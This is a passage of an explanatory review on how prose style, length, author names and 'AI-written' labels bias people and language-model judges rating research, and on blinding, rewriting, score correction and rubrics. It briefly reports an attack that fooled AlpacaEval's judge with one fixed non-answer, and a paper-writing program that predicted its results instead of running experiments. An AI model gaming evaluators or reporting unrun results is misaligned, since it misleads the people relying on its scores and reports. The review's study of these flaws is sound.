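Ji and colleagues also tried three ways of making the judges aware of style. They told the judges to consider its influence before scoring, had a large language model describe each text's style to them, or had a small trained detector describe it. The detector labels the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral prose, and adds an instruction, such as not to reward elaboration.

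| Method | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Recognition rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Told to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Style described by a large model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style described by the trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Telling the judge to consider style helped little on average, and for Qwen3.5-4B it made all three measures worse. Descriptions from the large model raised the win rate but also made scores much more sensitive to style. In the adversarial pairs, the weak idea is always written in persuasive prose, so a judge can win by marking down that style without recognizing which idea is better.

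The trained detector gave the best overall results, but it did more to help judges recognize substance than to stop them from responding to style. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, the average index rises slightly with the detector, from 0.43 to 0.46, while the recognition rate rises from 0.62 to 0.82. The detector was trained on ideas rewritten by the benchmark's own method, so it may do worse on prose from other writers and models.

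Another limitation is that some rewrites meant to change only style seem to have changed more than that. Human annotators found that 92.5% of the 240 style-only pairs in the paper's table kept their substance (the text gives 93.1% of 320 pairs). For the version that combined grand, novel and applied framing, the figure was 87.5%, and annotators considered the quality unchanged in only 82.5% of pairs. Where the substance or quality did change, a judge may have been right to change its score.

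The results for individual judges are also less precise than they look. The paper lists a standard error of 0.0012 beside a recognition rate of 0.86. That equals 0.86 × 0.14 / 100, which is the square of the standard error for 100 comparisons. If each rate is based on 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.035.

### Confident and hedged papers

A newer experiment, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), measured the direction of the effect and the judges' random variation, both of which the Style Bias Index leaves out. It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a hedged one, with instructions to keep the claims and evidence the same. Six models then reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

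| Judge | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Average ratings (confident, hedged) | Standard deviation of repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 | 0.49 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 | 0.85 |

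All six judges favoured the confident version. The average gain was under half a point for most of them, but it could still matter for papers near the acceptance threshold, which the researchers set at 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the two versions differently for 63% of papers, a higher share than GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each version received the higher rating almost equally often. A measure that ignored direction would make the model look highly sensitive to style, although much of the variation was probably random.

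The judges seem to have penalized hedging more than they rewarded confidence. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six judges rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions reliably above them. In another test with three of the judges, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores every time, while removing emphatic words reliably changed the scores of only one judge.

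Some of this penalty may be reasonable, because hedging can weaken a claim as well as its tone. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to change only the tone, but the hedged versions scored lowest of all the rewrites on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895 out of 1, or 0.935 after they removed the hedging and emphatic words).

The same judges barely distinguished between prose typical of native and non-native English writers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. To check that the method could detect a bias about style, the researchers told three judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style. All three then clearly favoured the native-style versions.

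A judge can agree well with people and still show these effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, yet its ratings of the original papers matched human reviewers' more closely than any other judge's did.

### Papers that models wrote

Judges may also respond to the many small features that make a text sound like a language model's. A judge that scores its own model's output higher than that output deserves shows *self-preference*. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a broader preference for model-written text. They collected 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write 100 more from the same keywords. A simulated review panel running on DeepSeek-R1 rated the model-written papers 6.21 on average and the human-written ones 5.94. The model-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs that shared keywords,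 and the human-written one in 26%.

The pattern also appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers, so it can't be only a matter of DeepSeek favouring DeepSeek.

Annotators didn't share the panel's preference in the 15 pairs where the panel gave the model-written paper the largest lead. They chose the human-written paper as better in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. If two people judged each pair, as these percentages suggest, that is 17 judgments against 10, which isn't enough to show that people prefer human-written papers.

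Style may explain the panel's preference, but so may the reported results. To save time, Li and colleagues had the program predict the results of its experiments instead of running them, so it could report whatever would best support its method. A reviewer who believed those results would have had good reason to score the paper higher, however it was written.

A controlled test avoids this problem. Li and colleagues had a model polish the human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain of 0.25 points that is almost as large as the original 0.28-point gap between human-written and model-written papers. This is good evidence that wording alone can raise a judge's score, although polishing may also have made some arguments easier to follow.

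It is less clear which features of the wording matter, because both relevant findings are correlations. The model-written papers used more varied vocabulary, but that may be because they were shorter, and short texts repeat fewer words. Among the human-written papers, abstracts with more negative words tended to get lower scores, perhaps because the judges disliked papers about risks or bias.

### Reading difficulty and length

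The largest study of stylistic features in model scores also relies on correlations. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared ChatGPT models' scores for 99,277 journal articles with expert scores and with measures of each abstract's length and reading difficulty. The models had scored each article from its title and abstract. British universities had submitted the articles to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality.

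Abstracts that were harder to read tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 subject areas, but higher expert scores in only 9. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, the correlation between reading difficulty and score was 0.33 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for the expert.

Nobody rewrote these abstracts, so the difficult ones may also have described more technical research, which ChatGPT might have rated highly in any wording. The comparison with experts also has problems. In the sample of 500, the "expert" scores were estimates by one of the study's own researchers. For the full dataset, the official scores of individual articles no longer exist, so each article received its department's average. Averaging hides differences between articles, which weakens any correlation between scores and wording and may make experts look less responsive to style than they were.

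Length had no consistent effect. Longer abstracts were associated with higher ChatGPT scores in 22 subject areas, including history and philosophy, but with lower scores in 7, including clinical medicine. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that the strict word limits and fixed structure of medical abstracts may explain the result for medicine. Li and colleagues' panel also preferred the shorter, model-written papers. So a judge that prefers longer text in one kind of material may not prefer it in another.

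### Approving unsound proposals

A judge that isn't swayed by style could still be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals extracted from ICLR submissions, leaving out the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' ratings, then asked 12 models whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

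| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Strict: assume a proposal is unsound unless it is clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

Strict instructions made the models reject far more proposals, both sound and unsound, but the gap between the two approval rates hardly changed. As in the experiments on belief bias, a higher bar for acceptance does not necessarily mean better judgment. GPT-5.4 separated the two groups best under standard instructions, approving 74.6% of sound proposals and 35.4% of unsound ones, but it rejected every proposal under strict instructions.

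The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some down for results that the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound.

The content of the proposals did affect the models' judgments. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measurements in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was less reliable at rejecting proposals with ordinary flaws. One proposal claimed that its method would be computationally efficient but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission but still approved the proposal.

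This study didn't vary style, so it can't show that good prose caused the approvals. A rule that used only a proposal's length approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the unsound ones. That gap of 21.8 points is slightly wider than the average model's but much narrower than GPT-5.4's. Length was therefore somewhat informative about soundness in these proposals, which came from papers that people had submitted, but it may not be in generated ones.

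### Choosing the best of a hundred

How much damage does a judge's taste for style do when a laboratory keeps only the top-scoring idea? Suppose that

score = merit + b × style,

where merit and style are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number b is the weight that the judge gives to style.

If b is 0, the winner is the idea with the most merit. The highest of 100 draws from such a curve is 2.51 on average. With any other b, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the top score averages 2.51 × √(1 + b²). On average, only a fraction 1/(1 + b²) of that score comes from merit. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected merit:

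2.51 / √(1 + b²).

| Weight on style (b) | Winner's expected merit | Ideas that a judge with b = 0 would need to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.40 | about 75 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | about 50 |
| 1 | 1.77 | about 16 |
| 2 | 1.12 | about 5 |

A small weight on style does little harm on average, even if it changes which idea wins, because the new winner is usually nearly as good as the old one. With equal weights on merit and style, the winner from 100 ideas is no better than the winner from 16 judged on merit alone. Its score is also misleading, averaging 3.55, twice its merit.

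The loss is smaller if better ideas also tend to be better written. With b = 1, the winner's expected merit is 1.77 if merit and style are uncorrelated and 2.17 if their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is −0.3, as it might be when the weakest ideas get the most polish, expected merit falls to 1.48.

Random variation in the judge's scores lowers the merit of the winning idea in the same way as a preference for style does. A laboratory can reduce this variation by averaging several of the judge's scores for each idea. But averaging doesn't remove a preference for style, because the judge reads the same prose each time.

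If a generator gives every idea the same polish, the formula adds the same amount to every score. The ranking stays the same, and the winner's expected merit is again 2.51. The higher scores matter, however, if the laboratory tests every idea above a fixed cutoff. With b = 1 and a cutoff of 2, about 2% of ideas pass when style is 0 for all of them. If style is 1 for all of them, about 16% pass, and the average merit of the ideas that pass falls from 2.4 to 1.5.

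Real judges won't follow the formula exactly. In SciStyleBench's selection test, every idea in a ranking had the same style, yet up to 15.9% of the selected ideas changed between rankings. This may be because some styles suit certain ideas better than others, but random variation and tied scores could also reorder the list.

Even when generated ideas are equally polished, their polish can bias a ranking that includes rougher ideas from other sources. Suppose a laboratory mixes 50 generated ideas with a style of 1 and 50 rough notes from its own researchers with a style of 0. If the two groups have equal merit and b is 1, a generated idea will rank first more than nine times out of ten.

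## Blinding and rewriting hypotheses in a common style

A laboratory that ranks polished machine-generated ideas alongside its researchers' rough notes can prevent some bias in two ways before anyone rates them. *Blinding* hides who or what produced each hypothesis, while *style normalization* rewrites all the hypotheses in a common style without changing their substance.

| Feature | Blinding | Rewriting |
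|---|---|---|
| Author's name, institution or "AI-written" label | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Wording, length, format and tone | Leaves them | Removes most differences |
| Irrelevant detail, such as a brain region | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless the rewriter changes the claim |
| Agreement with the rater's beliefs | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| An appealing mechanism with no evidence | Leaves it | Leaves it, but can make the missing evidence easier to notice |

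An economist who blames understaffing for the nurses' errors will probably still doubt the sleep hypothesis after both treatments.

### Hiding the author's name

Most experiments on blinding come from scientific peer review. In *single-blind* review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows who the other is.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and institutions. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then tested whether names and institutions helped predict the other group's recommendations.

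When reviewers knew who had written a paper, the odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from a top company. For a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable review, a famous author would raise the chance to about 35%, and a top company to about 41%. Reviewers who knew the names gave similar scores on average to those who didn't, so knowing the names seems to have changed which papers reviewers favoured more than how generous they were.

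These estimates may be too high. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38, so their scores measured quality only roughly. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh pointed out in 2019 that if famous authors also write better papers, rough scores will make some of that extra quality look like an effect of fame. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid more often for papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in a given paper. In Rebecca Blank's older experiment with 1,498 economics papers, blinding made no significant difference to authors at top universities.

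Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem of measuring quality by having all reviewers assess the same paper. It was written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review it and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author. These reviewers then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua or neither.

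| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Smith's name also raised reviewers' ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions, even though they could check this by reading the paper. The experiment can't show which group judged the paper correctly, or how large the effect usually is, because it tested only one paper by one laureate. But a reader of a one-paragraph hypothesis has less information than these reviewers had, and so may rely on the name even more.

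Some of the other invitations named an author. Of the people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper also gave milder reviews than reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation. A laboratory that lets raters choose which hypotheses to read should therefore hide the names at that stage too.

Hiding the source can also discard useful information, since some researchers and models propose better hypotheses than others. The laboratory can add this information back after the blind ratings, using records of how often each source's earlier hypotheses survived testing, so that the source counts only once and by a known amount.

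### Labelling text as machine-written

An "AI-written" label may lower ratings. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments in which nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

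Tiffany Zhu and colleagues found a similar preference with longer texts. Their raters couldn't tell human from AI writing in a blind test, but strongly preferred the text labeled "human", even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

A 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found no such effect. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated argument about a public policy and attributed it to an AI, to a human expert or to nobody. The label made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the argument was, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Perhaps the source matters less when a text includes reasons that readers can assess. If so, a label would affect judgments of a bare hypothesis more than judgments of one that comes with evidence.

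None of these experiments involved scientists rating hypotheses, but they suggest that Bao and colleagues' participants may have rated the hypotheses lower because they knew a model had written them.

They also suggest that blinding alone can make a comparison less fair. Suppose that an AI label lowers a generated hypothesis's rating by half a point and its polished prose raises it by half a point. The two errors cancel out. If a laboratory hides the label but leaves the prose alone, the generated hypothesis scores half a point higher than an equally good note by a researcher.

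### Style that reveals the source

Blinding also fails if readers can recognize the source from the text. Tomkins and colleagues cite work in which a program identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Human reviewers, however, often guess wrong.

Recognizing a language model may be easier than recognizing a person. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue passages by people, including scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations close in length to the human ones. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the extra training that turns a program for continuing text into a helpful assistant. The most accurate detection program flagged 9.2% of the texts written before post-training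 and 98.5% of those written after. So the recognizable style seems to come mostly from post-training, and it remains detectable when the texts are matched for length.

Some people can also tell machine-written text from human writing. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or a model. The majority vote was wrong on only one article. Raters who use these models every day may therefore recognize machine-generated hypotheses even when nobody tells them which ones they are.

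A simple way to check the blinding is to ask raters to guess the source of each hypothesis after they have rated it. If equal numbers of hypotheses come from two sources and raters guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

### Rewriting step by step

Rewriting can hide the source and remove differences in polish at the same time. One workable procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the claim, mechanism, prediction and evidence from each hypothesis.
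2. Put them in a fixed template with a length limit, such as 25 words per field. Write "none stated" if the original has nothing for a field.
3. Have a second reader compare the result with the original and mark anything that the rewriter added, dropped, strengthened or weakened.
4. Give only the corrected version to the raters.

Suppose a language model has written: "Nocturnal work profoundly fragments sleep, compromising working memory through the circuitry of the prefrontal cortex and precipitating a cascade of medication errors." A researcher's note on the same idea reads: "Night errors from broken sleep? Maybe working memory. Compare sleep trackers with error log. Sleep quality before 12-hour shift beat quantity in earlier study."

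| Field | Generated sentence | Researcher's note |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Broken sleep causes medication errors on night shifts. | Broken sleep may cause medication errors on night shifts. |
| Mechanism | Broken sleep reduces working memory through the prefrontal cortex. | Possibly reduced working memory. |
| Prediction | None stated. | None stated. Proposes comparing sleep-tracker data with the error log. |
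| Evidence | None stated. | In one study, sleep quality before a 12-hour shift predicted errors better than sleep quantity. |

In the common style, the generated sentence no longer sounds more authoritative than the rough note, and it is now obvious that only the note includes a test and some evidence. The rewrite keeps the reference to the prefrontal cortex because deleting it would change the claim, so a rater who finds brain regions persuasive can still give that claim too much credit.

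### Two attempts to control for presentation

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* used a similar procedure in its study of AI research ideas. The researchers and the model both filled in a template with a title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, experiment plan, test examples and fallback plan. A language model then edited every proposal to match the wording and format of a sample, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and every example.

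The team checked the result in two ways. Experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The first author also compared each rewritten human idea with its original to make sure nothing was missing.

Both checks have limits. The team describes the first check as small, and even with 40 guesses, a 50% result would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The first author helped design the experiment, so an outsider would have been a more independent second reader. The instructions for the model also included replacing mentions of older Claude and Llama models with the latest versions, which is a small correction to content rather than style.

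The template had no length limit. The human ideas averaged 902 words and the AI ideas 1,186. If those counts are from before editing, the AI ideas were probably still longer afterwards, because the instructions forbade the model to drop any content. Reviewers could then have responded to the length or the extra detail.

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, tried to control for detail without rewriting the hypotheses. Their program looks for general laws that could explain how well-known machine-learning methods behave, then uses those laws to propose improvements. They compared 60 of its hypotheses with 12 that the same models wrote when asked directly. Because the two sets differed in detail, they had four model judges score all the hypotheses again on the core idea alone, ignoring any advice on implementation. The program's hypotheses still scored higher.

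This is weaker evidence than a rewrite would provide, because the judges still read the details they were supposed to ignore. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, telling judges to consider the influence of style hardly reduced that influence. The three human experts in Lin and colleagues' study didn't take part in the check. Cutting the implementation advice from the text before anyone scored it would have been a better test, and easy to run.

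One of their comparisons also gave the program a built-in advantage by setting the best of five of its hypotheses against a single direct one. The best of five usually wins even when all six are equally good on average. Their comparison of averages doesn't have this problem.

### When rewriting goes wrong

A language model asked to tidy up the wording of a weak idea may also improve the idea. The researcher's note about the nurses proposes a comparison without giving the expected result. A rewriter might add that nurses with more broken sleep will make more errors, and raters would then be judging the rewriter's idea.

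One way to detect such repairs is to plant a known flaw in each of about 20 hypotheses, such as a missing prediction or a test that couldn't distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals, and count how many flaws remain after the rewrite. If the rewriter fixes six of the 20, its output isn't a fair version of the originals.

A laboratory can also have one group rate the original versions and another rate the rewritten ones, since reading an idea twice can make it seem truer. Suppose generated hypotheses average 6.2 and researchers' notes 5.0 in their original wording, but 5.6 and 5.5 after rewriting. The generated hypotheses' lead has shrunk from 1.2 points to 0.1. Either the original wording produced most of that lead, or the rewriter repaired the notes and damaged the generated hypotheses. The laboratory can't tell which from the ratings alone, so it also needs the planted flaws and the second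 reader.

A rewriter can also delete something that matters. A 25-word limit might remove the condition that the effect occurs only in nurses who rotate between day and night shifts, which would turn a narrow claim into a broad and less probable one. Rewriters can easily drop hedges too. To check for these losses, a specialist who has rated the short version can read the original and say whether the rating should change, and why. If specialists often name the same kind of missing detail, the template needs a field for it.

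A rewriter can also make every hypothesis equally polished. This is fair to hypotheses competing in one batch, but it can raise all their scores and make gaps in the reasoning harder to see. Short, plain entries like those in the table are safer than flowing paragraphs. To check the effect of rewriting, the laboratory can mix in hypotheses whose test results are known but unpublished, rewritten in the same way. If raters distinguish the true ones from the false ones less well after rewriting than before, the rewriting has obscured useful information.

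### Correcting the scores afterwards

A laboratory can estimate how much style affects the scores and subtract that amount, instead of changing the text. Developers of language model leaderboards have done this on a large scale.

In AlpacaEval, a language model judges each model's answers against those of a reference model. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the judge's choices and used it to estimate how often each model would win if both answers were the same length. Before this correction, the reference model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be brief to 64.3% when it was asked to be wordy. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%.

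The correction adjusts only for the features it measures. Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reached a corrected win rate of 86.5% by giving every question the same response, which answered none of them but confused the judge. AlpacaEval is also out of date as a ranking of current models, because its reference answers come from a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023.

Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, introduced a similar correction called *style control* in August 2024. It adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. In 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, made the adjusted ranking its default. Its developers acknowledged that longer answers may also be better, in which case the adjustment removes some credit for real quality.

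The same problem can be serious for hypotheses. Suppose again that score = merit + b × style, where b is the judge's weight on style. If merit and style have a correlation of r, a simple regression of scores on style will estimate the effect of style as b + r, because it can't separate the judge's taste from the real link between good writing and good ideas. Subtracting that estimate leaves

corrected score = merit − r × style.

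The judge's preference has gone, but the correction now penalizes good writing. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected merit of the top-scoring hypothesis out of 100 would be:

| Weight on style (b) | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.17 |

In this example, the correction helps only if the judge gives style more weight than merit. If the judge ignores style, the correction does as much damage as giving style and merit equal weight would.

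Leaderboards are less exposed to this problem because they have many answers from each model and can estimate the effect of length by comparing a model's longer and shorter answers. A laboratory usually has only one version of each hypothesis. It can estimate b better by rewriting a random sample in a different style, having separate raters score both versions, and using the average difference for the correction. This keeps the link between style and merit out of the estimate, provided that the rewriting didn't change the substance. The correction still assumes that style affects every hypothesis equally, so it may be too large for some and too small for others.

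## Structured rubrics and other changes to the judging task

Besides changing what a rater reads, through blinding and rewriting, a laboratory can change what it asks the rater to do. In *holistic* rating, the rater gives a hypothesis one overall score. In *structured* rating, the rater answers a fixed list of questions, called a rubric, and bases the overall judgment on the answers.

Structured rubrics should limit the *halo effect*, in which one good impression raises a rater's scores on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that supervisors' ratings of a person's separate qualities seemed implausibly similar. A rater who likes the prose of the hypothesis about nurses' errors might give it high marks for novelty, feasibility and evidence. Those marks would look like three independent points in its favour, although all of them reflected the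 prose.

A good idea can be good in several ways, so similar scores on different criteria don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore measured how strongly a model's scores for different aspects of an essay correlated after allowing for the essay's overall quality. When six cheaper models scored each aspect in a separate request, the median of this remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that scoring each criterion separately is an easy precaution for a laboratory that uses a model judge.

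### Separate questions first, overall judgment last

In 2019 Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted structured job interviews to business decisions. Their *mediating assessments protocol*, which appeared in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, has three parts:

1. Decide in advance on a handful of factual questions that matter to the decision.
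2. Score each one on the evidence that bears on it, without being influenced by the other scores or by colleagues.
3. Discuss the overall judgment only when every question has a score.

For example, a team studying a possible acquisition would end each chapter of its report by rating how strongly that chapter's evidence supports or weighs against the deal. The board would discuss these ratings one at a time before anyone commented on the deal as a whole. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that people form an overall impression quickly, from little evidence, and then revise it too slowly. Delaying the overall judgment makes an early impression less likely to influence the later ratings.

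The protocol still allows some intuition. Its designers advise against giving each score a fixed weight, and recommend starting with any question that could settle the matter, such as whether a new technology works at all. Their view comes partly from Kahneman's work for the Israeli Army in 1956, when interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' success poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the average of the six predicted performance better. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

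There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it thought it saved time and improved some investments, but according to the article, measuring its effects will take years.

### Better judgments or just more agreement?

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Job interviews provide a good test of accuracy because employers later see how well people work. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the correlation between interview ratings and job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, which means the ratings account for about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance. The standard estimates from 1998 were 0.51 and 0.38, so the revision lowered both figures but widened the gap.

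The results also vary a lot between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, a structured interview would be expected to score below 0.18, no better than the average unstructured one. In structured interviews, interviewers also usually ask every candidate the same job-related questions, so they get better information as well as a better way to score it. A rubric for hypotheses only improves the scoring, unless it makes raters look for evidence outside the text.

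The closest evidence from science is about agreement between raters. The US National Institutes of Health refused to adopt separate ratings for each criterion in grant proposals because nobody had compared them with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, made that comparison with conference talks. Participants rated each talk either overall or on each of five criteria. Raters using the five criteria agreed more in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In a second experiment, with posters, the advantage wasn't significant.

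Simple averaging could explain much of this. If the random errors in five ratings are independent, their average has less than half the random error of a single rating. This reduction helps a laboratory find true hypotheses only if the criteria are related to whether a hypothesis is true.

Model judges also agree with one another more than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave several models the same rubrics for essays, dialogues and answers to questions. On the seven collections with graded scales, four of the models had an average agreement of about 0.60 with one another and 0.39 with the human ratings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors in the human ratings may explain part of this gap. But in one collection of chatbot replies, a rule that ignored the replies and always predicted the same scores exactly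 matched the human ratings 60% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for the three general-purpose models.

The models also made the same mistakes. When either of two specialized scoring models was confidently wrong, the general-purpose models gave the same answer at least 86% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first, even when both use a rubric. These conclusions held when the general-purpose models scored one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric, so a smaller halo effect doesn't guarantee more accurate scores.

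Exam rubrics work much better, apparently because they contain the answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations graded answers to twelve exam questions under three conditions.

| What the graders had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria, score levels and the official answer | 0.880 |
| The official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference as long as the graders had the official answer. An untested hypothesis has no official answer, so these results give no reason to expect a rubric for hypotheses to be as reliable. The experiment didn't include graders who had the criteria but no answer, which would have been the condition most like rating a hypothesis.

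### A rubric for the nurse hypothesis

A short rubric can direct raters to what seductive prose makes them overlook. The one below has sample answers, with invented numbers, for the claim that broken sleep causes nurses' extra errors by reducing working memory.

| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| What observation would count against it? | Night nurses who sleep soundly during the day make as many errors as those who sleep badly. |
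| What evidence exists apart from the text? | In one study, sleep quality before a 12-hour shift predicted errors. The rater knows of none on nurses' working memory. |
| How probable is each required link, given the earlier ones? | Night work breaks up sleep: 0.9. Broken sleep reduces working memory on shift: 0.6. Reduced working memory causes the extra errors: 0.5. |
| What is the best rival? | Understaffing at night. |
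| How often have such claims held up? | In 4 of the laboratory's last 20 tests of similar claims. |

As with the five-step chain, the rater should multiply the links instead of averaging them, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27.

The last question gives a second way to estimate the same probability. A success rate of 4 in 20 is odds of 0.25. If the rater thinks the sleep study's result is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the odds become 0.5 and the probability 0.33. The two estimates, 0.27 and 0.33, are close enough. If they had been 0.27 and 0.80, the rater would need to find out which input was wrong. Multiplying the two estimates would be a mistake, because both are estimates of the same probability.

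The success rate depends on which claims count as similar. A rater who chooses the comparison claims after reading a persuasive hypothesis can pick a group with a high success rate, so the laboratory should choose the group beforehand. If the laboratory has no records of similar claims, the rater should answer "unknown" rather than guess.

The rater answers all five questions before giving an overall probability and a separate score for whether the hypothesis is worth pursuing.

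### How one loose item lets style back in

Many rubrics include an item such as "The hypothesis is clear and well motivated." Raters can hardly answer it without judging the prose, and in the experiment by Ji and colleagues, style affected clarity scores the most. Suppose a polished hypothesis gets 5 on this item, a rough note gets 3, and the two are equal on four other items. The polished one's average is then 0.4 points higher, which could easily decide its place in a crowded ranking. If raters score this item first, the halo effect may widen the gap.

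A better item is one the rater can answer by pointing to specific text, such as "Does the hypothesis state what to measure and which way it should change?" Elegant writing is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test.

Scores also need definitions. If an item only says "Evidence, from 0 to 3", one rater's 2 may be another's 1, and a confident tone can be enough to tip the balance. *Anchored descriptions* say what each score requires:

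| Score | Evidence apart from the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rater can find none. |
| 1 | Studies support a related claim, such as that tired people react more slowly. |
| 2 | At least one study found the predicted relationship in nurses or similar workers. |
| 3 | An experiment changed the supposed cause, and the predicted effect followed. |

On this scale, the general claim that broken sleep causes errors gets a 2, while the working-memory step gets a 1 at most. Only another study, not better writing, could raise either score.

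Shared anchors also help with differences in strictness. The scores from the 12 models in Sunkavalli's main study correlated about equally well with human scores for Brazilian exam essays (0.47 to 0.56). But the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a fixed pass mark would have passed many more essays with some models than with others. Adjusting each model to match human scores on 100 sample essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. A laboratory could do something similar with old hypotheses whose results it knows.

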